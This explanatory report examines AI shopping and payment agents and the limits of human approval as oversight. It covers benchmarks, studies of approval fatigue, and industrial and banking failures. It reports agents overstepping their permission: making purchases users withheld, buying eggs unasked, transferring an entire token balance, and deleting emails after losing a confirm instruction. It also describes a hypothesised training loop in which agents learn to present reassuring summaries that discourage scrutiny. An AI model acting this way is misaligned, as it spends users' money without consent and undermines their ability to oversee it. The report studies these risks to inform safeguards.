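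Finally, they turned each person's rule into a short policy card, with lines such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the agent's instructions. Every model improved. The table gives the share of purchases each model made among the cases where the person had withheld permission:

| Model | Without a card | With a card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
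| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

The agents also asked much more often, in 32% of cases instead of 4%, but they missed 36% of the purchases that the person would have allowed, instead of 15%. The researchers had written each card from the person's answers to the same cases used in the test, so the experiment shows how well a model follows a good card, not how good a card would be for new purchases. A model can also ignore a card in its instructions. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best performer, ignored the person's wishes in one case out of nine, which is a reason to enforce the most important limits, such as a spending cap in a mandate, outside the model.

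### What the newest models get right

None of the 16 models was among the leaders by December 2026. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models, including some of those leaders, on the related skill of paying correctly. In 80 tasks, the models had to buy data from simulated sellers within a budget and account for what they spent. They paid in a digital currency worth a dollar a unit, and most payments were less than a cent. Some sellers charged above their listed price, asked for payment twice or delivered the wrong data.

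Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Other current models did far worse. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the models together did so in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A user can't assume that an agent is careful with money because another model from the same company is.

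In one of these tasks, the careless agent spent less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the seller another tenth of a cent for a document it already had, and spent 1.3 cents in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought the document from someone else for one cent, spending 2.2 cents in total. Chen and colleagues passed Opus and failed Sonnet. That is right if the aim is to avoid rewarding dishonest sellers, and if the same habit would lead an agent to pay a $6,000 invoice twice. But a client who cared only about the cost of this task would have preferred Sonnet's result.

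The benchmark comes from a company that runs the service through which the agents reached the models, and each model attempted each task once. More importantly, the tasks have right answers that an agent can work out from a price list and its own receipts, so they don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 would buy the final-sale shoes without asking. An agent can keep excellent accounts and still misjudge when it needs permission, just as the older models respected a stated limit almost perfectly but ignored a shopper's stated dislikes.

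PayBench would come closer to testing permission. Conor Plunkett, who works on payments for AI agents, describes its method in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people raise money for research, but gives no results. The test pairs each unsafe case with a nearly identical one in which buying is right, so an agent that refuses everything fails half of it. In one unsafe case, shipping takes a charger above the user's $50 limit. In another, a $1 trial turns into a subscription at $39 a month. In a third, the agent could split a $130 order into two of $65 to stay below the amount that needs approval. Where the right answer depends on what a user would want, Plunkett plans to survey ten people and keep the case only if at least seven agree. This gives the test clear answers, but it leaves out many cases like those of Shimizu and colleagues, where reasonable people disagree and the agent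 has to know what its own user wants.

### Would the user notice?

A user who spots a bad purchase in time can often return it and correct the agent, but Mittal and colleagues found signs that people will miss some of the worst failures. Among 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, they identified 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected, for example by exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. They then showed examples of such failures to 73 experienced users. The failures these users rated most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, and users who had never experienced a failure rated it as harder to notice than users who had.

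Most of the posts came from communities that use agents to write software, where a mistake can go unnoticed in thousands of lines of code. An unwanted delivery of washing powder is easier to notice, but a mistaken purchase that looks right is harder to catch. For example, an agent might buy the usual brand from a more expensive seller, or book a hotel room at the expected price that the user learns is non-refundable only when they try to cancel.

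## Does asking a person to approve each transaction keep them in control?

A person can approve a payment without understanding what it will do. On 11 August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent $894 million of its own money to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, after three people had approved the transaction. Human approval is still the most obvious protection against a bad payment, and ChatGPT Wallet requires it before every purchase.

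The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the appeal judgment in the lawsuit that followed, describes what each of the three saw. Citibank collected Revlon's payments on a $1.8 billion loan and passed them to the lenders. That day Revlon wanted to pay $7.8 million in interest. Some lenders were also exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, so staff had to rebuild the loan in Flexcube, the bank's loan software. The easiest way was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and send the principal to an internal "wash account".

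Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless staff overrode the default. According to a manual, they had to enter the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to keep the principal in the bank. All three reviewers believed it was enough to fill in PRINCIPAL.

The first employee filled in that field and emailed a colleague that the principal was going to the wash account. The colleague reviewed the transaction, believed the same, and told a senior manager so by email. The manager replied that it looked good. When the colleague released the payment, the software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. The warning gave no amount, and he did mean to send the interest, so he clicked yes to continue. Afterwards the first employee saved screenshots that listed $894 million under "Amount Paid". He saw nothing wrong, because he thought the money had gone to the wash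 account.

The colleague found the error the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits. Lenders returned about $385 million when Citibank asked. Ten investment managers, acting for 126 other lenders, kept about $500 million. In 2021 a trial judge let them keep it, under a New York rule that sometimes allows a creditor to keep a mistaken repayment. The Second Circuit overturned the decision in September 2022 because the managers had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due for another three years. In December 2022 Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reported that the bank had settled with all ten.

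How much a second or third approval helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss a given error 6.4% of the time (0.4³). But if all three misunderstand the software in the same way, the second and third reviews add nothing. Each email also told the next person what to expect.

Because the program mostly sends money out of the bank, a warning that money is about to leave is not much use. If the warning had given the total, about $902 million, nobody could easily have mistaken it for $7.8 million of interest. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Citi's chief executive called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate.

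### Automation bias, approval fatigue and routine

The Citibank reviewers misunderstood how the software worked. People also approve bad transactions even when they have everything they need to spot the problem. Researchers have two main explanations for this.

One reason approval may not keep a person in control is automation bias, which means trusting the system over other evidence. Suppose the software reports that an invoice for 24 boxes matches the delivery, but the bookkeeper has a note from the assistant who counted only 20. She may approve the invoice anyway because the software passed it. This can happen as easily on the first decision of the day as on the last.

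Approval fatigue is when reviewers become less careful as requests for approval pile up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they are approving. A bookkeeper might compare a note with the invoice at nine in the morning but not at four in the afternoon, after 200 invoices.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds a third influence, anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval request always shows the decision first. A shop manager who walks the aisle and then writes an order has to form her own view of what the shop needs. If the software shows her an order for 45 boxes and an "Approve" button, she can approve it without forming one.

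Routine makes these problems worse. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that people mostly use fast, automatic judgement for routine decisions and don't easily switch to slow, deliberate reasoning in the middle of a task. A reviewer who has approved 40 ordinary orders in a row is therefore poorly prepared to think hard about the next one.

Reviewers also learn from experience that checking is a waste of time. If one invoice in 200 is wrong, someone who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.5% of the time. There is a 61% chance that 100 invoices in a row will contain no error (0.995¹⁰⁰). When reviewers miss an error, they often don't find out, so the miss feels like another correct approval.

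### How often people say yes to agents

Claude Code is a coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its requests for permission.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's own coding agent. Under manual approval, the agent would have had to ask its user to approve 720 of them. A second AI model reviewed those 720 and refused seven. A careful person who agreed with the model would have approved 99% of the requests.

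Someone has to plant an error to find out whether people are paying attention to what they approve. In a coding study for Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

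Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published these results to explain why it was making that alternative the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, since people who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. But even testers who had seen few requests approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not have solved the problem.

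A shopping agent's requests should be easier to judge than a coding agent's. Most people can see that $400 is too much for a toaster, but it takes some expertise to see that a line of code will delete a database. How carefully people review a request also seems to depend on what it is about. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its individual actions. Plans probably deserve rejection more often, and users may reject one just to change a detail, but the difference suggests that people do consider a request when they have a view on its subject.

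Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval turned off, and 62% of users have either turned it off at some point or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. Trębacz and colleagues saw similar behavior at OpenAI. Some users gave the agent full access to their computer, and a sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write in that language. A shopper who got tired of questions about washing powder and allowed any purchase from Amazon would be doing much the same.

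### When more reviews catch fewer errors

If attention runs out, each unnecessary request uses up some that a more important one may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a simple model. A reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one in review number n is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C))

Each review after the first C lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it settles at 20%. If C is 25, the sixtieth review has a reliability of 30% (1 − 0.02 × 35 = 0.30), and from the sixty-fifth onward the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

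Suppose an agent proposes 100 purchases in a day, and ten of them, spread evenly through the day, are mistakes. A person who reviews all 100 has an average reliability of 56% and catches between five and six of the mistakes. Now suppose software selects the 40 most suspicious purchases for review, including nine of the mistakes, and approves the rest. The person's average reliability over 40 reviews is 94%, so they catch between eight and nine mistakes, about three more than when they reviewed all 100 purchases.

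The improvement depends on which purchases the software selects for review. If it picked 40 at random, they would include about four of the ten mistakes, and the person would catch fewer than if they had reviewed everything. In this example, the selection has to include about six of the mistakes to match a full review. Extra reviews do harm only when they delay the transactions that need scrutiny until the reviewer has little attention left.

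Turan ran a simulation of this kind with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulated reviewer saw only those that scored above a threshold. With C at 25, the safest threshold sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. With C at 50, the safest threshold sent 72% to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw every action.

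This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, so the simulation can show what follows from this kind of fatigue but not whether people tire in this way. The model also overstates reviewers' accuracy, as Turan acknowledges, because real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh. Anthropic's testers were far less accurate than the model's fresh reviewers. In the example of 100 purchases, a reviewer who caught 17% of mistakes in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that would catch about one mistake in ten by reviewing everything, and about 1.5 in ten by reviewing only the 40 suspicious purchases. Selecting what to review would therefore help such a reviewer only slightly.

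### Letting users write the rules

One way to ask people less often is to let them decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this approach with two others. The 113 participants, all US residents and none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through one simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan counted as overreach.

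One group of 34 people had to approve or deny each of 18 actions. For a second group of 44, an AI model had already reviewed the actions and passed eight, so participants decided only the other ten. A third group of 35 set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

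People asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with 54% under automated review and 40% under standing rules. In the automated review group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so the 54% also reflects human decisions. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between standing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

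The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to an average of 10.9. But writing them took time, and people did not spend reliably less time overall (129 seconds, against 142 for approving everything).

The rules blocked so little because most of them only told the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. When the assistant then asked to take an overreaching action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

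The table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when the assistant asked them about it:

| Action | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
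| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |

Approving one of these actions was sometimes reasonable. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport, which is sensible before a flight, and some people who approved the lounge pass may have wanted one. But all three groups read the same descriptions of the same actions, so differences in taste should have largely evened out between them.

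The people with standing rules saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category, and those who had chosen "never" might have refused it. This can't explain much of the difference for purchases. The assistant asked 31 of the 35 about the lounge pass, and 19 approved. Even if the other four had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, still well above 32%. This matters more for private messages, because the assistant asked only 23 people.

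Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation too. The group with standing rules faced fewer requests than the group that approved everything, and 18 decisions in an eleven-minute session are too few to wear most people out. Perhaps people who write rules feel they have already been careful, or assume that any request that still reaches them has passed a check. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, and the experiment can't identify them.

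The choice of "ask" is easier to understand. A single rule for spending money has to cover both the airport ride the user requested and the lounge pass they didn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" fits. But this doesn't explain why 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information. Both of the actions that involved it were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything the user wanted. People did not know what the assistant would try to do, and "ask" must have seemed the cautious choice.

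The shoppers in the study described earlier also chose "ask first" about half the time. Yan's results suggest that their answer may then depend on both how the question arises and whether they want the product.

Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company that asks customers whether they feel in control of their shopping agent would therefore learn little about how many unrequested purchases they let through.

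Yan's participants risked nothing, because the assistant had no access to their money or messages. People might read more carefully before spending $25 of their own, or they might be busier and read less. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited more for the standing-rules group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the people assigned at random, the standing-rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved everything, compared with 20 points in the full sample. So the later recruits did not create the result, though only 16 people in the random sample had written rules.

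### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

The testers' attention declined within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is also a slower decline, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's actions, a person has to pay attention, follow what the agent is doing and know the task well. People who leave the task to the agent get less practice at it and may lose the skill to do it by hand. Users also want the agent to finish, even though they are supposed to be looking for reasons to stop it. For example, someone who is asked about a lounge pass while packing for a flight mostly wants to get the question out of the way.

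They also describe how the agents themselves could make this worse. Developers commonly train AI models on people's reactions and may count an approval as a success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will give users even less reason to look closely. A shopping agent trained this way might learn to present one product with a reassuring sentence and leave out the cheaper alternative. This could happen without any developer intending it if approvals are a poor measure of whether the user made a good decision.

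Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop as a possibility but have not observed it. Much of their evidence for long-term decline also comes from other activities. For example, they cite early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from approving a grocery order.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that better explanations and records of the agent's reasoning would give people what they need. They partly agree, but reply that users rarely read explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor the reader's judgement. The emails at Citibank were explanations of this kind, since they gave a clear but wrong account of where the principal was going.

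Another objection is that people will need to oversee agents less as the agents get better at doing what their users want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, that existing rules require human oversight now, and that training on users' preferences won't help if users prefer agents that discourage scrutiny. For routine purchases, the objection is stronger than they allow. A household doesn't need a perfect agent, and by the break-even rule, fewer reviews are worth doing as errors become rarer. But reviewers probably also become less likely to catch each error, because people who almost never see errors stop expecting them. A firm that keeps reviewers to catch rare, expensive mistakes may be relying on a catch rate it measured when mistakes were common.

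Critics also say that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people using a search engine evaluate results, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

Some evidence suggests that Claude Code users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they have stopped approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. The two groups may differ in other ways, since people who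 dislike the agent presumably stop using it long before their 750th session. This kind of supervision also requires a task with many steps and enough time to stop it before the damage is done, as when a programmer sees an agent start to rewrite the wrong file. It would not help a shopper whose agent has already booked a non-refundable hotel room.

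## What happens when the automated system stops, or goes wrong faster than people can react?

A person who steps in only when an automated system goes wrong needs the skill to do the task by hand and enough time to do it. If a supermarket's ordering system stops, the staff may have days to respond but no recent practice at ordering. Even skilled staff may have only seconds to respond when a payment system keeps running and sends money to the wrong place.

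### Why people are least ready for the hardest cases

The best-known argument about lost practice comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial plants. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automatic controls and takes over when they fail. A failure usually means that something unusual is wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than normal, but months of watching have left them with less. Operators get less practice as the system gets more reliable, so Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the most spending on training.

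Operators lose knowledge as well as manual skill. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. They also keep a mental picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, a buyer who orders vegetables every morning knows which supplier is running late and how much is already on the lorry, but someone who takes over from a failed ordering system starts without that knowledge.

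Experiments support parts of this argument. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target in both directions. A shop manager overshoots in a similar way if she doubles an order because the shelf is empty, then cancels the next one because the stockroom is full. Because these studies compared experts with novices, they show how much skill helps but not how quickly an expert loses it by watching a machine.

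Other experiments, published in 1950, found that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from too many requests. Keeping the operator busy alongside the computer may not help. In a 1980 experiment by Ephrath, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

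Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. She also reported a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, and that their successors would not have those skills. An accounts department loses similar skills when the last bookkeeper who matched invoices by hand retires.

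### Marks and Spencer goes back to clipboards

Criminals broke into the computers of Marks and Spencer (M&S), a British food and clothing chain, in April 2025. The chairman, Archie Norman, said they got in on the 17th by impersonating someone and that the company noticed two days later (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). M&S then shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack.

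M&S disconnected its warehouse management systems, which halted online orders, shop collection of online orders, and in-store ordering, according to its *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025). Staff did the forecasting, ordering and replenishment by hand, and the shops stayed open. Norman told MPs that shop staff had to work in ways they had not used for 30 years. The company's general counsel advised other firms to make sure they could run on pen and paper.

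The cost of manual work is clearest in M&S's food business, where sales rose by 7.8% in the half-year but the operating margin fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. On sales of £4.5 billion, that fall equals about £140 million of lost profit. M&S attributes most of it to food that it threw away or sold at a discount because people were allocating stock by hand. A new packaging levy of £24.5 million accounts for about half a percentage point of the fall.

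Some of this waste was probably deliberate. M&S says it was protecting suppliers and keeping food available, so staff may have knowingly sent shops more than they expected to sell. That fits the ordering formula, which calls for more safety stock when demand is harder to predict. Even well-practised staff would have faced this problem without their usual data, so the £140 million doesn't measure lost skill alone.

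Home delivery of online orders resumed in June and collection from shops in August. In November, M&S said it had recovered almost all its operational systems. Norman estimated that each week without online sales cost about £10 million in profit. The clothing business suffered for longer, because stock arrived late for its season and M&S had to sell it cheaply months afterwards. Annual profit from fashion, home and beauty products fell from £478 million to £213 million.

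Norman told MPs that the attack's estimated cost was £300 million in lost profit before insurance. M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show a profit before one-off items of £671 million, down from £881 million the year before, even with a £100 million insurance payment included. M&S counted another £131 million in costs separately, mostly for repairing its systems. Higher taxes also reduced profits, so the attack doesn't account for the whole fall.

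A retailer could reduce such losses by keeping duplicate systems ready. Norman said that banks do this, perhaps with three times the cloud capacity they need, but that a retailer can't really afford it.

### A food distributor without its ordering system

United Natural Foods (UNFI) delivers groceries to about 30,000 locations in North America. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an intruder got into its systems on 5 June 2025 and that the attack interrupted supplies to shops, including branches of Whole Foods. UNFI shut down its operating systems the next day. According to UNFI (2025), most of its warehouses were sending and receiving goods again by 13 June, with manual workarounds where necessary.

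UNFI restored its main electronic ordering systems by 16 June and its other core systems by 26 June. On a call that July, its managers estimated that the company had lost $350 million to $400 million in sales and $65 million to $75 million in pre-tax profit (*United Natural Foods, Inc. Special Call*, 2025). Lost sales accounted for $40 million to $50 million of the lost profit. About $20 million went on manual work, more expensive purchasing and spoiled food, and $5 million on outside experts. Without their usual software, warehouse staff had worked overtime and picked and shipped goods more slowly.

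UNFI's annual sales were about $31.7 billion, or $1.7 billion every 20 days. If all the lost sales fell in the 20 days before the core systems returned, the company still made nearly four fifths of its normal sales. The manual fallback was expensive but mostly worked, though electronic ordering was back for the second half of that period. UNFI's estimate excludes its customers' losses. Grocers with empty shelves had not been attacked themselves and could do nothing to repair UNFI's systems. UNFI itself was profitable again in the same quarter of 2026, according to The Shelby Report (2026).

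### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

M&S and UNFI both chose to switch systems off and accept the cost. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, left a faulty system connected while its staff looked for the fault. On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 small customer orders, the software kept placing orders after it had filled the original ones, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The same fault could occur in any ordering system, although share trading is not routine purchasing.

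Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. An old function called Power Peg had once done this, with a counter that told it when to stop. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, gives this sequence:

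| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers. |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter elsewhere in the software and doesn't retest Power Peg. |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code that reuses the switch for Power Peg. A technician misses one of the eight servers. |
| 1 August, 8:01 am | An internal system starts sending staff emails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens. |
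| 9:30 am | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without stopping. |
| Next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven good servers, so those start running Power Peg as well. |

Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarm, lagged in heavy trading and could not stop orders.

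Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate these positions grew, they would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. A person watching the screen could not have enforced that limit, but software could have, if Knight had connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. Bainbridge had argued that if a failure in a nuclear reactor develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that if nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

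The damage from a repeating error is roughly

loss = r × m × (t₁ + t₂)

where r is the number of wrong transactions per minute, m is the average loss on each, t₁ is the time it takes to notice the error and t₂ is the time it takes to stop it. Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute and lost an average of $115 on each. A clerk who made the same $115 mistake every five minutes would have lost about $1,000 in 45 minutes. Knight's staff noticed a problem almost at once, so most of the loss came from t₂. They had no procedure that told them when to disconnect the system, and their attempted repair made the fault worse.

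Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send wrong orders. After the 2012 loss, a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

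### Have AI agents made costly purchases?

Documented cases of AI agents spending money by mistake are so far either small or poorly sourced. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a columnist describes asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen and had them delivered. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol*, the bill was $31.43 and the user had asked only for a price comparison.

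A larger mistake involved Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that held its own cryptocurrency tokens. Instead of sending someone the amount they had requested, it sent its entire balance, worth about $441,780 according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Other reports valued the tokens at $250,000. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* explains that the recipient got only about $40,000 for them because there were too few buyers. Both accounts come from cryptocurrency businesses, and the higher valuations are poor measures of the loss because nobody could sell the tokens at those prices. But the transfer was irreversible, so the agent's owner could not ask a bank to return the money.

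An agent can lose an instruction to ask before it acts. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her email. It had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting messages. She had to switch off her computer to stop it, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*. Similarly, a shopping agent that asks for approval when a household tests it on a few small orders could stop asking when it handles the whole month's shopping.

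The small number of cases is weak evidence that agents are safe, because agents have had few chances to make expensive purchases. As late as June 2026, security checks, retailers' policies and a lack of common standards made it hard for customers' agents to complete any purchase, according to Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026). Firms also have little reason to publicise their agents' mistakes.

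### The same mistake in many places at once

If a human buyer misreads a price, one shop's order is wrong. If a thousand shops use the same model, a fault in it can make all their orders wrong on the same day. Suppose each of N shops has a chance q of placing a bad order on a given day, and let ρ be the correlation between any two shops' errors. The average number of bad orders is Nq whatever the correlation, but the variance is

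Var = Nq(1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 shops each place one order a day, and each order has a 1% chance of being wrong, there are ten bad orders on an average day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about three, so there are rarely more than 20 bad orders. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 32. If the errors are perfectly correlated, no orders are bad on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 are bad on the remaining day. A wholesaler can arrange emergency deliveries for 20 shops, but not for 1,000.

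Davidovic and Tourpe describe how automated payments could go wrong faster than people can react. Agents built on similar models, with similar goals, may respond to the same signal at once. Suppose a million agents are set to earn the most interest, and a bank raises its savings rate. If they all move money within a minute, the banks losing deposits suddenly need far more cash to settle the transfers. Payments then queue, and some fail. Much of the harm falls on the payment system and on people whose payments didn't go through, so the agents' owners have little reason to prevent it.

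Davidovic and Tourpe doubt that human approval would be enough protection, because many failures may arrive together with little time to judge them. Holding payments until someone approves them could also make the shortage of cash worse. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that failures can arise from interactions between different firms' agents, and that no single firm has the controls to stop them.

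This is mostly a prediction, because Davidovic and Tourpe reason partly from the behaviour of trading algorithms, and agents still make too few payments to strain a payment system. The shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues suggest that different companies' models have different tendencies, so some of their errors would not happen at the same time. But users of the same model are exposed to the same tendencies, and an update can change these for everyone at once, as one did with Gemini.

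Firms can share a failure even without AI. Thousands of grocers ran short of food in the same week because they all relied on UNFI. But one correction can also repair a shared system for everyone, whereas a thousand buyers with different bad habits would each have to be corrected separately.

### The errors that automation removes

People make many everyday mistakes that software doesn't. The Knight disaster began when a technician copied new code to seven servers and forgot the eighth. A program that installed the code on every server would have prevented this mistake, which the SEC thought a check by a second person could have caught. Wang's credit card study showed that automatic payment also prevents a great deal of forgetting.

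Food waste at M&S rose when people took over ordering and fell when the automated systems returned, which is some of the best evidence that automatic ordering does better than people. But the people were at a disadvantage because they had to improvise without their usual records. A firm that had always ordered by hand would presumably have wasted less. Davidovic and Tourpe expect agents to reduce human error in checking payments against regulations, but they don't give error rates for people and agents doing the same work.

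Even if automation reduces the average loss, it may concentrate the remaining losses in a few bad days. Suppose a system saves a firm £2 million a year by preventing routine mistakes but has a one in 50 chance each year of a £30 million failure. The failure costs an average of £0.6 million a year, so on average the system saves more than it loses. But a firm with £20 million in reserves could still go bankrupt in the first year, before the savings had built up.

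## Who is answerable for a purchase or payment that no person made?

Suppose a user who wants two bags of coffee beans for $30 tells an AI agent to restock the household's coffee. The agent rates a $400 espresso machine with a year's supply of beans as the best value and buys it with the card saved in its settings. To get the $400 back, the user could argue that there is no contract with the shop or that the payment was unauthorised. If both arguments fail, the user can try to return the machine or claim the money from the company that runs the agent.

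### Is there a contract with the shop?

In the United States, a purchase that software makes without a person's involvement is almost certainly still a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is law in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its section on automated transactions, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The agent and the shop's checkout can therefore bind both the user and the shop.

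The order also counts as the user's own act. The Act's drafters treated software as a tool of the person who uses it, and gave the example of a computer that sends a purchase order when it receives certain stock figures. That computer does what someone set it up to do, whereas the agent took "coffee" to include a machine. But an order counts as the user's even if they didn't foresee it.

The Act lets people cancel a mistaken order only if a person made the mistake while dealing with someone else's software. A shopper who types 20 bags instead of 2 can cancel if the website gave them no chance to correct the error. They must also tell the shop promptly and follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and they must not have used the goods. A shop can avoid this rule by showing a confirmation page. In the coffee example, the user made no typing error and the agent chose the wrong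 product, so the user has to rely on ordinary contract law.

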